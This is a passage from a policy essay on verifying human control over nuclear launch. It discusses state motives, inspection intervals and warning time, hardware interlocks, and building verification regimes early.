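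**When a state mainly wants a good reputation**, its declarations prove least, because it earns that reputation by making them. It has an incentive to keep its promise only where others would notice a breach. A rival can strengthen that incentive by making reports regular and public, so that a missing or evasive one stands out. The 2025 General Assembly resolution asked for such reports on a voluntary basis, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. A government that reported anyway, and included its failures, would be accepting some damage to its reputation in order to be honest.

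The rival usually won't know which motive is strongest, and different officials in the same government will have different ones. The rival can then favour measures whose value depends least on motive. An interlock makes automatic launch harder whatever its owner wants, and a serious fail-safe review finds faults even if a president ordered it for publicity.

### If motives change faster than inspections

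Matching a verification method to a state's motive is useful only if the motive lasts. Inspection regimes take years to negotiate, while a coup attempt or a new missile can change what leaders want within weeks. If, for illustration, the chance of such a change were 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one during five years of talks would be 41 percent. Inspections designed for the old motive would then check the wrong thing. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024, and more than two years later they had agreed on an incident channel with no announced starting date. Even established regimes are in decline. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

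The objection is strong against plans that rely on reading motives accurately, but weaker against measures that slow a state down after its motive has changed. If converting a system to automatic launch takes a time *r*, and inspectors visit at intervals of *i*, the rival gets at least *r − i* of warning, provided the inspectors recognise what they see. For example, if replacing interlocks across a missile force takes 12 months and inspectors come every six, the rival has at least six months to protest, negotiate or change its own forces. If the conversion needs only a software update that takes a day, the same inspectors might provide no warning. This is a good reason to begin with hardware, even though software causes more worry.

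As another partial answer, Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with powers and precedents that let governments close its gaps quickly when they want to. After verification failed in Iraq, governments were able to strengthen a system that already had inspectors and rules. Nuclear command has no comparable system, and it would be better to start designing one before a frightening false alarm.

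A state whose motive has changed might also expel the inspectors. Its rival would then know that something was wrong, but not whether the state had built an automatic path or only feared that the inspectors were choosing targets.

None of these answers helps much to verify that people have a real chance to refuse, because that chance can disappear without any change to the equipment. A commander can cut the time for checking an alarm from ten minutes to three with a single order, and inspectors of the equipment would not detect it.
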